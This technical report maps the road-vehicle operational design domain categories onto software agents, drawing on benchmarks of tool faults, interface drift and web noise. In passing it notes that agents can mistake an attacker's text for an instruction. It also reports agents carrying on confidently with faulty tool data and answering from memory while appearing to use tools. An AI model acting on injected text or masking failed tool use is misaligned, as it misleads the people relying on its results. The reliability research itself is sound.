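# Scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements: testing the vehicle operating-domain categories on software agents

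## How vehicle standards divide an operating domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions that an automated system is designed for. The term comes from road vehicles. A driverless vehicle may drive well in a park in dry weather and badly on a motorway in a storm, so its ODD specifies the kinds of road, amount of rain and type of traffic it is designed for. Each condition in an ODD is called an attribute. The concept matters most in the middle of the industry's scale of automation. At Level 3 a human driver must stay ready to take over, and at Level 4 the vehicle drives without that backup, but only inside its ODD. At Level 5 the ODD is unlimited.

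Two documents have shaped how the industry writes ODDs. BSI, the British standards body, published PAS 1883 in August 2020. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that BSI produces quickly to meet an immediate need. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published ISO 34503 in August 2023. Both documents sort every attribute under three top-level categories: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

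Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick was the technical author of PAS 1883. Khastgir (2020), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, describes a real off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The vehicle could use space shared with pedestrians but not public roads. It could run in wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, and light or moderate snow. The operating domain excluded potholes but allowed shallow standing water. It also included pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, animals and non-motorised traffic.

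### Who wants an ODD, and why

Developers want an operational design domain (ODD) because nobody can test a vehicle everywhere. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, connect the ODD to what the car industry calls the "billion-miles" challenge, in which more automation means more situations to test and more evidence to gather for a claim of safety. An ODD limits those situations to the conditions the developer is prepared to take responsibility for. It is also used in the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Skoglund and colleagues wrote out ISO's taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, with one module for each top-level category, so that software could check an ODD for errors. When they entered a lane speed limit of 31, above the maximum of 30,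 the program rejected the entry and identified the line containing the error.

A regulator needs to know which conditions a developer's claim covers. In June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials across the system's ODD. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary written before the vote, the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD by its geographic limits, roads, weather and lighting, and other road users and traffic. PAS 1883 divides the ODD in nearly the same way, except that Khastgir puts geography under scenery. Public authorities can also use an ODD when buying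 services. For example, a city council might write one into a tender for a driverless shuttle.

Insurers appear only briefly in PAS 1883. Khastgir lists them among those an ODD helps to understand where automated vehicles may go and what they can do, and the insurer AXA XL sat on the steering group. He does not say how insurers would use an ODD. Presumably they want to price the risk of driving on particular roads in particular weather and, after a crash, to establish whether the vehicle was still within the conditions its maker designed it for.

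ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), standard 34503, distinguishes the ODD, which concerns the system, from the target operational domain, the real conditions the system will meet where it works. These conditions may go beyond the ODD. For example, a gust of 20 metres per second in the Olympic Park would have been part of the target domain but outside the trial vehicle's ODD. In practice no ODD can cover everything that occurs in the target domain, so ISO wants developers to plan fallback manoeuvres that begin when the vehicle leaves its ODD. The standard is inconsistent about which domain is larger. In one sentence the target domain is often the larger, in another the ODD is expected to be, and in a third either is possible, which is surely right.

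In current usage, a software agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. To finish one job, it might search websites, edit files, query a database and send messages. Like a vehicle, it works better under some conditions than others, and interest in the operational design domain (ODD) has already spread beyond cars. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) treats the ODD as a general tool for AI-based systems, useful both as a shared description of operating conditions and as a basis for monitors that detect when a system has left them. No published work seems to look for a counterpart to each of the three vehicle categories in a software agent's surroundings, so any such mapping is tentative and needs to be justified.

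### The three categories in PAS 1883

Khastgir defines scenery as the non-movable elements of the vehicle's operating environment. These include road type (motorway, minor road, shared space), lane width, junction layout, and zones such as the area around a school. Scenery can still change, since it includes temporary structures such as roadworks and detours, and the road surface may be icy, flooded or covered in leaves.

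Environmental conditions are "weather and other atmospheric conditions". Khastgir specifies rainfall in millimetres per hour, and asks for the period and area of measurement because rain can vary within seconds and tens of metres. Wind takes two values, an average over some minutes and a peak gust. Daytime means light above 2,000 lux, and night means light below 1 lux. The category also includes fog, dust, smoke and connectivity, although the definition does not mention connectivity. Khastgir notes that weather can affect every function of the driving system, from perception and planning to vehicle control, which sets this category apart from the others.

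Dynamic elements are all movable objects and actors in the ODD during the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of driving, excluding the choice of destination and trip planning. The category's attributes include traffic density, flow rate, the type of road user, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Anything that can move qualifies, so parked cars count as traffic. The category also includes the subject vehicle, which is the automated vehicle whose ODD is at issue, with its speed as an attribute.

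Khastgir sorts attributes into categories by kind and gives them all equal importance. A limit in an actual ODD can combine attributes from different categories. One of his example systems has a top speed of 70 miles per hour in dry weather and 40 in rain, and another can use motorways only when there is no rainfall. He warns that a checklist may fail to capture such limits, so he also offers a format in plain sentences.

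### How the wording changed

BSI withdrew PAS 1883 on 25 March 2025. According to its foreword, BSI withdraws a PAS once its content appears in, or as, a British Standard. ISO still lists the first edition of ISO 34503 as published. PAS 1883 is still easier to study in detail, because ISO charges for the full standard and its free preview stops in clause 7, just before the taxonomy begins. The ISO wording compared here comes from that preview, which also contains the definitions from a draft sent out for voting in July 2022.

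| | PAS 1883 (2020) | ISO draft (2022) | ISO 34503 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Non-movable elements of the vehicle's operating environment | Same | Same, with a note that non-movable elements need not be static |
| Environmental conditions | Weather and other atmospheric conditions | Weather, other atmospheric conditions and information technology connectivity | Weather, other atmospheric conditions, connectivity, and other conditions of the environment not defined as scenery |
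| Dynamic elements | Movable objects and actors within the time frame of the driving task | Same | Same |

The 2022 change to the definition of environmental conditions was mostly a formality, because it added connectivity, which Khastgir had already placed in that category. The 2023 change goes further, and the category now covers everything in the surroundings that is not scenery. Taken literally, the wording does not exclude dynamic elements, since scenery is its only exception. ISO presumably relied on the ordinary difference between a condition and an object to exclude them.

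The wider definition has been slow to spread. When ISO published the standard, *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2023), a reproduced University of Warwick press release, still described environmental conditions as weather and other atmospheric conditions. Readers who know the standard only from such summaries will have the 2020 category in mind.

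The note on scenery gives two examples of non-movable elements that are not static, traffic lights and movable bridges. Khastgir had treated traffic lights as scenery from the start, and had allowed for signs whose speed limits vary. The sensible interpretation is that "non-movable" means staying in one location, so a bridge that opens and closes still qualifies. Allowing scenery to change in place is the more consequential of the two changes for software, because little that an agent reads stays the same for long.

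### Adding attributes

The best grounds for extending the taxonomy beyond cars are in PAS 1883, which allows users to add attributes and sub-attributes where the specified ones do not adequately represent their operating environment. It says they should avoid additions that conflict with those specified. This permission appears in a commentary, which is not binding under BSI's conventions. However, a neighbouring binding clause requires an ODD definition to stay open to new attributes that arise from consultation among the parties concerned. ISO kept the idea by including a clause on extensibility in its rules for the format of an ODD.

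It is less clear how far the permission to extend the taxonomy goes. The Olympic Park checklist is a useful precedent, since the trial team marked lane widths, lane markings and road signs as "not applicable" and went on using the taxonomy. Applying it to a software agent would remove far more. An agent has no lanes, rain or traffic, so nearly every specified attribute would drop out, leaving only the three categories and their definitions. Khastgir was writing for people who needed to add an attribute to a vehicle taxonomy. He supplies a method for extending it, but it would be a stretch to cite him as an authority for a version that covers software agents.

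The ban on conflicts is more helpful because it limits what users can add. Filing a movable actor under scenery for convenience, for example, would break the taxonomy. A fourth top-level category is a harder case. PAS 1883 requires a classification into three, which suggests that a fourth would conflict. But Khastgir also calls the three categories attributes, and users may add attributes. The stricter reading is better for testing the scheme, because the taxonomy could never fail the test if users could add a category for every awkward case.

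### Three tests

Neither standard explains how to judge whether its categories suit anything other than a vehicle. The three tests below are this report's proposal and are not part of either standard. They check whether the categories cover every condition, whether each condition belongs to only one category, and whether an engineer can tell from the category how to check the condition. The vehicle taxonomy itself does not cleanly pass all three, which matters when applying them to software agents.

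Coverage means that every condition the system depends on to work safely has a place under one of the categories. An ODD need not list every condition, which ISO concedes is impossible. Time of day is a good test of coverage for cars. Khastgir's definition of an ODD gives time-of-day restrictions as an example, but the nearest attribute in his taxonomy is daylight, which he defines by illuminance. A rule against driving during the school run has no obvious place in the taxonomy unless one expresses it through school zones or traffic density.

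The effect of a missing attribute depends on how an ODD handles conditions it does not specify. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a machine-readable format from the standards association ASAM. The restrictive mode excludes unspecified conditions, and the permissive mode includes them. A missing attribute therefore makes a restrictive ODD too narrow, which is inconvenient, but it makes a permissive ODD cover conditions that nobody considered. Since 2023, ISO's remainder clause has made coverage easy to achieve, perhaps too easy, so a condition covered only by that clause should count as a weak pass.

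When a condition has a single place in the taxonomy, two engineers who classify it independently will choose the same category. Street lights are an awkward case in PAS 1883 because they are fixed road structures, which makes them scenery, and also Khastgir's example of artificial illumination, which makes them an environmental condition. Rain is similar, since the rainfall is environmental and the wet road is scenery. A reasonable defence of both cases is that the taxonomy separates an object or a surface from the state of the air and light around it. But unless everyone applies that distinction in the same way, one team may assume that the other has checked the condition, or the two may set contradictory limits.

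The test of checking is the most demanding, and the one that makes the categories worth having. If a category does not help an engineer decide how to check a condition, it is a label on a drawer. Khastgir's attributes suggest a pattern, though he does not draw it himself:

- Engineers can survey scenery in advance. Lane width, the curvature of a bend and the type of junction are the same on the day of the trip as on the day of the survey.
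- Environmental conditions call for measurement in units, against a threshold. Millimetres of rain per hour, metres per second of wind and lux are all of this sort.
- Somebody, or some sensor, has to follow dynamic elements live, because where a cyclist was a minute ago says little about where she is now.

This pattern is a by-product of the classification, since the BSI and ISO documents both exclude test procedures and monitoring requirements from their scope. It also has exceptions. Traffic density needs live observation but also has units, and Khastgir classes snowfall by how far a human observer can see. The exceptions in scenery matter most for safety, because a developer who trusts the pattern will rely on a survey that may be months old. For example, PAS 1883 classes ice on the road as scenery, but a survey made in July would miss it.

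## Websites, files and programming interfaces as scenery

The resources a software agent works on are the things it reads or changes, such as websites, files, databases and programming interfaces (channels through which one program requests data or actions from another). Resources are the closest match for scenery because they usually exist before the task begins and the agent has to find its way through them. The table pairs the scenery attributes in PAS 1883 with their nearest counterparts. These pairings are inferences from the definitions and appear in neither standard. A pairing helps if it gives the specifier (the person who writes the ODD) a condition that someone can check.

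| Scenery attribute | Software counterpart | Does the pairing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Web domains, company accounts, network segments | Yes, as a list that software can enforce |
| Lane specification | Data formats, interface schemas | Yes, for the form of a request but not its effect |
| Access control, toll plazas | Logins, payment pages | Yes, as places where the agent can stop |
| Road works | Maintenance, trial features | For maintenance, but hardly for trial features |
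| Junctions | The choice among available tools | Partly, because the number of options matters |
| Drivable area | What the agent can read and write | Partly, because reading and writing need separate limits |
| Signs | Documentation, robots.txt | Partly, because companies disagree about which signs to obey |
| Slopes, bends, tunnels, buildings, vegetation | None of any use | No |

### Pairings that help a specifier

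Khastgir's zones include geofenced areas, school zones and regions. For an agent, a geofence becomes a list of web domains, company accounts and network segments (parts of a network separated by a firewall). This list is easier to enforce than a boundary on a map, because a vehicle has to estimate its position, while a program can check every address the agent requests against the list before the request goes out.

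An ODD should name the account as well as the domain, because the same app can look different to different users. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that people's records and usage history shape what their apps display, and that existing robustness tests have largely neglected this. The network matters too. In *WebFovea* (2026), which tested a web agent on 100 tasks, the researchers could not reach 16 of the sites from their network.

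Lane specification corresponds to data formats and interface schemas. A schema lists the fields that a request must contain and the type of each. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed the tools available to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They renamed parameters, left outdated examples in the descriptions and added extra tools with similar descriptions, but did not change what the original tools did. In a set of 200 tasks, the model failed 45 that it had got right before the changes. A program that checked its requests against the schema flagged all 45 as invalid or incomplete.

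A schema covers only the form of a request, however. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes requests that still fit the schema after the program handling them has changed. The same request may then send data to a different destination or have a different effect on a record, much as a road could keep its markings but lead to another town. An ODD should therefore name a tool's release as well as its schema.

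The experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues also gives some support for matching junctions with the choice among tools, because the extra tools caused most of the harm. Khastgir classifies junctions by layout, which has no software equivalent, but the number of options at a junction corresponds to the number of tools. An ODD could limit how many tools the agent has, or exclude tools whose descriptions overlap.

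Logins and payment pages are good places for an agent to stop and hand over to a person, so an ODD can exclude them or set a spending limit. Unlike a toll plaza, which admits any vehicle whose driver pays, a website may block a visitor because it is an agent. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how online shops treat automated customers, one large network now by default blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on new domains. The specifier therefore needs to decide what the agent does when a site blocks it, which is a separate question from whether it has the right to use the account.

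Planned maintenance closely matches road works, since both have a place, a start and an end. Trial features, which a company shows to some users so it can compare designs, fit less well. Everyone on a road meets the same road works, but two users of a website may see different versions at the same moment without knowing about the trial.

The ODD should include temporary obstructions. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and mobile tasks, with and without 42 kinds of disturbance, such as pop-ups that cover a button, content that loads late and contradictory labels. The disturbances cut the agents' success rates by 13.8% to 78.6% relative to the clean versions, even though an agent needed to succeed only once in three attempts.

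### Pairings that mislead or are only verbal

Drivable area seems a natural match for everything the agent can reach, but a vehicle uses a road only by driving on it, whereas an agent can read a file, change it, or both. A single list of allowed files would leave out this distinction, which is the one that matters most. If the agent misreads a file, it may give one wrong answer, but a bad edit leaves the file wrong for everyone who uses it afterwards.

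Khastgir divides signs into information, regulatory and warning signs. Documentation resembles an information sign, and website owners also post something like regulatory signs for automated visitors. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes several. The robots.txt file lists what crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, may read. The Cache-Control setting limits how long a copy of a page may be reused, and the Retry-After setting gives the time a client should wait before trying again.

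The comparison with road signs fails on who must obey. A speed limit applies to every driver, but AI companies disagree about when robots.txt applies. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* quotes OpenAI's position that, when a person triggers the request, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic says that its bots respect the file, with no exemption for such requests, and xAI's documentation does not address the point. A vehicle's ODD needs to specify only which types of sign the system can handle, but an agent's ODD would also have to specify which ones it follows. Road signs also look different from their surroundings, while an agent reads rules, documentation and ordinary text in the same form, and so can mistake an attacker's text for an instruction.

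Other pairings are only verbal. Road tunnels and network tunnels share a name, but a road tunnel matters because it changes the light and blocks positioning signals, and nothing similar happens to an agent whose traffic passes through a network tunnel. Comparing a steep hill to a long document would not help anyone decide when a document is too long.

### Resources change without notice

Engineers can survey a road in advance because roads change slowly and the authorities usually announce road works. The owners of websites and programming interfaces can change them at any time without telling the people whose agents depend on them.

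*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured how many web tasks had gone out of date in a random sample of 650 from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset that includes a recorded series of correct steps for each task. About 47% of the tasks either were invalid, for example because a site had removed a feature, or had outdated recorded steps. This figure overstates the difficulty for an agent, since moving a menu makes the recorded steps wrong without making the task impossible. It is a more reasonable guide to how an ODD goes out of date, because a survey of sites also records how they were at one time.

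Counts of tasks that have become impossible are lower and more open to dispute. *RMSWeb* (2026) excluded 55 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, another set of tasks on live websites, because they were out of date and changing the dates would not fix them. The list came from the developers of the Browser Use agent, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues that many of the tasks on it were merely difficult. Even when a task is still possible, the right answer may have changed. In *WebFovea*, 13 of the 100 reference answers no longer matched the live site, either because the data had changed or because the answer relied on a different definition.

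The best evidence on programming interfaces comes from *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Across the published versions of 515 servers, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. In weekly tests of remotely hosted servers over three months, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

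In one study, a language model imitated developers by changing the code of 123 servers, one kind of change at a time, while keeping the original functions. Twelve models then attempted the same 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced by three and five rounds of changes. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, or about 14% each. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by only about 5%, so stronger models may cope better.

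One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. On the original server, the agent searched by city and found them all. After an update, the search tool's description included a note that station codes were available from another tool. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between only one station in each city, and missed the trains between other stations. Its score fell from perfect to 5.

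The agent's requests in this example were valid, which was typical. Planning and reasoning errors rose by about a third, while badly formed requests did not increase significantly. The schema check that caught the small model's mistakes would probably miss most of the planning and reasoning errors. Liu and colleagues also found that adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, while removing one lowered them by only 0.13, which fits the earlier result about extra tools.

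The experiment favored the original versions, because the team generated the tasks from the original servers and kept only those that could be solved with the original tools. The team also tested 50 older versions of real servers, and the models did worse on these than on the current versions. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 6.63 on the old versions and 7.56 on the current ones. The results confirm that the version affects performance, but not that updates usually lower it.

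How the agent reads a page also affects how much a redesign changes its success rate. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in the styles of different periods of the web, with the same tasks and data. When Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, worked from screenshots with labels on the controls, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the version. When it read the page's code instead, the rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8%. People scored 97.1% on every version. Ishmam and Marino tested only small models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current agents, but the gap between the two ways of reading is large enough to record in an ODD.

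A survey of resources therefore needs an expiry date. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, lists the 23 web addresses its scoring depends on and describes regular manual checks of them, to be automated only once the automatic results consistently match the manual ones. A specifier could treat the date of the last check as an attribute, and place a site outside the ODD when that date is too old. The agent's own notes also need an expiry date. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's stored examples of how to use a tool become invalid when the interface changes, and that developers rarely track versions in these records.

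### The agent changes its own scenery

A single trip makes no noticeable difference to a road. Khastgir lists damage caused by traffic, such as ruts, but it takes thousands of vehicles to make a rut. An agent's task, however, is often to change a resource. The train task ended with an instruction to add the trains to a travel list in a file called work.md, so an agent that left the file unchanged would have failed.

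A vehicle's ODD can describe roads without describing what the vehicle does to them, but an agent's ODD has to cover both the state of a resource when the agent finds it and the states the agent may leave it in. A specifier might let the agent add lines to the travel list but not delete any, or limit how many database records it can change in one task.

An agent also has to work with the results of its earlier edits, whereas a vehicle that takes a wrong turn leaves the map unchanged. For example, an agent might enter the wrong date in the travel list and later use the list to book a hotel. The booking would be wrong even though the file was correct when the specifier checked it and nobody else has changed it since.

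Stopping is also less safe for a software agent than for a vehicle. Under PAS 1883, a vehicle in difficulty comes to a stable, stopped condition to reduce the risk of a crash. An agent that stops halfway through an edit may leave a resource in a worse state than if it had finished or never started, for example by deducting a payment from one account without adding it to the other. Its fallback may need to include undoing its partial changes.

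Repeated tests are harder for the same reason. A vehicle can drive through the same junction a hundred times, but an agent that books the last seat on a train changes the conditions for the next run. Wu and colleagues partly solved this problem by using saved copies of websites, and Ishmam and Marino by building their own, so each run can start from the same state. But nobody can reset a live booking site this way, so tests on copies give little evidence about what an agent's edits do to other people's work.

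### Is "non-movable" the right criterion?

Variable speed signs, wet roads and ISO's movable bridges all count as non-movable because they stay in one place. A developer therefore knows where the vehicle must look for them, but not what state they will be in.

Signs and bridges are manageable because they have few possible states. A sign shows one of a small number of speed limits, and a bridge is either passable or not. Some resources are similar, such as a record field that can only be "open" or "closed". A redesigned website is not manageable in this way, because it can take a form that nobody has tested. Wet roads are in between, since the amount of water varies continuously but engineers know how water affects tyres.

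The criterion "non-movable" barely distinguishes one software resource from another. Nearly every resource stays at an address, even a share price that changes every second, so nearly all of them would count as scenery.

"Changes more slowly than the task" would be a better criterion because it matches the reason for having the category, which is that a check at the start will usually still hold at the end. The standards already limit dynamic elements to the time frame of the driving task in a similar way. On this criterion a price list would be scenery for a two-minute lookup but not for a job that lasts a week, which is reasonable, since an ODD describes one system and its work. However, even a website that is redesigned only once every few years may change in the middle of a task. The agent's developer can rule this out only by using a fixed version or getting a promise from the owner.

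"Not changed by the agent" is easier to apply, since giving the agent read-only access is enough to satisfy it. But it is too broad, because a news page that its editors update every few minutes would count as scenery as long as the agent never edits it. It even fails for vehicles, since Khastgir lists automatic access control as scenery, and such a barrier rises because the vehicle has arrived.

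Either criterion would also remove resources from scenery without giving them a suitable place elsewhere. Under ISO's wording, a file that the agent edits would become an environmental condition, alongside rain and fog. PAS 1883 contains a better solution. Khastgir classifies every sign as variable or uniform, and as full-time or temporary, and keeps all of them under scenery. A specifier could do the same for resources by recording who can change each one during the task, and the answer would determine how to check it:

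| | The agent only reads it | The agent also writes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else changes it during the task | Check it once in advance (a fixed release of a programming interface) | Save a copy first and compare afterwards (a private copy of a file) |
| Others may change it during the task | Read it again just before relying on it (a price in an online shop) | Read it again just before writing, and confirm the result (a shared customer record) |

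The shared customer record is the example furthest from anything in the vehicle standards. An agent might read a customer's address, spend ten minutes on other parts of the task, and then save the whole record, overwriting a new address that a colleague entered in the meantime. Both acted correctly on what they could see, and a survey of the database beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

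## Latency, load and outages as environmental conditions

A software agent also depends on conditions outside the content of any file or website, such as how quickly services respond, how busy they are, and whether its requests reach them. These conditions are like weather in that they vary from hour to hour and the agent's developer does not control them. The comparison is more useful for writing a specification than for explaining where the conditions come from.

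### A latency condition in the form of a rainfall condition

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the reply. Khastgir gives no format for it, but his format for rainfall, which specifies a unit, interval and area, is easy to adapt. He also gives intensity bands, which users may replace with their own. The latency column in the table is an inference, and its numbers are illustrative.

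| | Rainfall in PAS 1883 | Latency for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Millimetres per hour | Seconds from sending a request to receiving the full reply |
| Interval | The user's choice, for example one minute | Five minutes |
| Spatial scale | The user's choice, for example one pixel of a rainfall radar map | One named service, called from one named network |
| Bands | Light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 | Fast below 1, moderate to 5, slow to 30, severe to 120, outage above 120 |

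An ODD can then set limits by band. An agent that books travel might search and book while latency is fast or moderate, only search while it is slow, and stop and tell the user when it is severe. The Olympic Park trial used a single limit of 10 millimetres of rain an hour, which is near the bottom of the heavy band.

The specifier also has to choose which statistic to use for latency. Suppose an agent sends a service 100 requests in five minutes, and 94 replies take half a second each while the other six take a minute each. The median, or middle value, is half a second, which is fast. The mean is about 4 seconds, which is moderate. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of replies arrive, is 60 seconds, which is severe. PAS 1883 addresses a similar problem with two wind values, an average and a gust. A latency condition could set one limit for the median and another for the 95th percentile.

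### Counterparts of weather, particulates and connectivity

Load, the amount of work a service is handling, is the nearest match for rain. Load often follows a daily pattern, whereas an outage may begin without warning. Khastgir captures a similar difference by letting users record the type of rain, which indicates how quickly it sets in. People outside a service can rarely see its load, only the slow replies and refusals that result. An ODD should therefore limit latency and the share of requests that fail, rather than load itself.

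Particulates such as fog correspond to noisy or partial tool results. In both cases the object is intact but the system has a poor view of it, as when a search returns only half of a list. Fog can be measured by meteorological optical range, the distance over which a standard beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength, but tool results have no comparable measure. A program can count the replies that fail a format check, but a wrong price in the right format would still pass the check.

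A faulty result can also look exactly like a good one, whereas fog is rarely mistaken for clear air. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents working with real tools, then ran them again with a fault in a tool's response. The 12 types of fault included timeouts and week-old values. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent carried on confidently with the wrong data instead of crashing.

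Connectivity is easier to place because Khastgir already classes it as an environmental condition. He writes that "data quality and latency are essential" for vehicles that rely on positioning signals or a dispatcher's commands. This is the best support in PAS 1883 for treating latency as an environmental condition. For an agent, connectivity means network reach, which is the set of services it can contact from where it runs.

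Khastgir puts signal problems in more than one category. Interference zones, where tall buildings or dense foliage disrupt a signal, are scenery, while interference from roadside transmitters is part of connectivity. The distinction is hard to defend, since a transmitter stays in one place just as a building does, but it shows that a signal problem can count as scenery when it belongs to a particular place.

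### Evidence that these conditions affect agents

Meta introduced Gaia2, a test of agents on a simulated smartphone, in *ARE* (2025). *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,120 scenarios, which use 12 apps and 101 tools. People wrote 800 of them, 160 for each of five abilities, including Time. The other 320 reuse a sample of 160 scenarios, once with noise and once with other agents in place of the apps.

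Noise means random tool failures, changes to the tools' signatures (the inputs they accept) and irrelevant events such as spam emails. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 31.2% of the sample with no noise, 35.0% at the low level, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the high level. Froger and colleagues do not consider the effect of low noise significant. Tool failures may not explain all of the large fall at higher levels, because the team also increased the number of irrelevant events. Those events come from other parties, so a vehicle engineer would call them dynamic elements.

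GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best Noise score in the main results, 35.4%. All the models in those results are from 2025 or earlier. As of June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was DeepSeek-v3.1 Terminus, from 30 September 2025, with 17.5% on Noise and 1.9% on Time. The leaderboard therefore does not show how current models would do.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of faults more cleanly in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They put a program between the agent and its tools to delay replies, drop them, replace them with error messages or alter their content. Two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted 25 tasks in three agent frameworks, the software that passes requests from the model to its tools and returns the results. Repeats and fault-free controls brought the total to 1,350 runs. Another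 model scored task completion out of 10, and faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23.

Even with faults, the agents completed between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, so an operator who checked only for crashes and timeouts would have noticed few problems. The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

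The mix of faults came from public reports about 1,774 tool servers, and 91.3% were permanent faults, which recur until someone repairs the server. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred in the runs were of kinds that come and go. The experiment therefore tested conditions more like a collapsed bridge than a storm, which passes by itself. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that their source, GitHub, over-represents persistent faults, presumably because reproducible problems are easier to report.

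Researchers use very different mixes of faults in their tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), timeouts make up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20%, network errors 15%, and incomplete, malformed or empty replies the remaining 10%. In the mix that Iannillo and colleagues used, delayed and dropped replies make up 9.7% and altered content 19.1%. A car maker can look up how often it rains heavily in Glasgow, but agent developers rarely have such records for the services they use. The result of a fault test therefore depends partly on the researchers' assumptions about how often each fault occurs.

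Testing one fault at a time reduces this dependence. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes runs with only timeouts, only rate limits or only partial replies, all at the same intensity. A specifier needs results like these to set a separate limit for each condition. Khastgir also asks developers to consider combinations, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, so the specifier needs some mixed runs too.

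At the same failure rate per call, a longer task is more likely to meet a failure. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate to each tool step rather than to each task. If each call fails independently with probability p, a task with n calls has at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the latency example, 6% of replies took a minute, so an agent that makes ten calls has a 46% chance of at least one such delay. Real failures tend to cluster, which lowers that chance but makes several delays in one task more likely. Either way, an ODD that limits the failure rate should also limit the number of calls.

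### Each service has its own weather

A vehicle is in one place at a time, so one rainfall reading can describe its surroundings. But within a minute, an agent may use a fast calendar, a slow database and a booking site that is down, so the specifier needs a separate latency reading for each service.

The right limit also differs between services, because an agent can complete some tasks without them. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, a task about game trends that needed live data lost 97% of its score, while a unit-conversion task lost 19%. In one run the larger model did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but only 1.2 for its use of tools. Such an agent may seem to tolerate outages when it is giving answers that nobody has checked against the tool.

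Some conditions affect many services at once, such as a failure of the agent's own network connection or an outage at a cloud provider that hosts several of the services. These are the closest counterparts of weather. The latency of one service is more like ice on one road, which Khastgir classifies as scenery even though the weather caused it. His interference zones also support treating one service's latency as scenery.

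### Load that the agent causes

An agent can trigger the rate limit that stops it, whereas a car does not cause the rain it drives through. A rate limit is a cap on how many requests a service accepts from one customer in a given period. Suppose the cap is 60 requests a minute and a company runs six copies of an agent on one account, each sending 12 requests a minute. Each copy is well below the cap, but together they send 72 requests a minute, so the service refuses some of them. If the copies immediately retry the refused requests, they add to the load.

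Agents do retry in this way. Iannillo and colleagues found retry loops in 38 runs, with agents calling a failing tool about four times in a row on average. A program injected the faults, so the retries did not overload anything. But the number of faults still depended on the agent's design. Runs in one framework encountered an average of 8.6 faults, compared with 1.8 in another, apparently because the first made more calls.

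An engineer can often tell whether the agent caused a problem by pausing the agent. A cloud outage continues while the agent is paused, just as rain continues after a car stops, but a rate limit that the agent caused will clear once the rate-limit period ends.

For load that the agent itself causes, the ODD needs a limit on the agent rather than on its surroundings, such as a maximum number of requests a minute across all copies. This limit fits under the dynamic elements in PAS 1883, where Khastgir lists the subject vehicle's speed. Request rate is fairly similar to speed, because the operator can set it and a high value makes other conditions harder to handle.

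### The clock runs while the model computes

Driving depends partly on what Khastgir calls "split-second reactions". A language model may take many seconds to choose one action, and the world changes in the meantime. The Time scenarios in Gaia2 measure the effect of this delay by keeping the simulated clock running while the model generates its response. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. An action counts as on time if it comes no more than 5 seconds before or 25 seconds after the right moment.

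More reasoning made GPT-5 better at ordinary tasks but worse at time-sensitive ones. On Execution, which tests long sequences of actions, it scored 31.9% at its minimal reasoning setting, 52.7% at low and 69.2% at high. On Time, the scores at the same settings were 5.2%, 2.3% and 0.0%. Froger and colleagues then reran the Time test with responses that took no simulated time. GPT-5 at the high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow responses therefore caused much of the difficulty, but the scenarios were hard for other reasons too.

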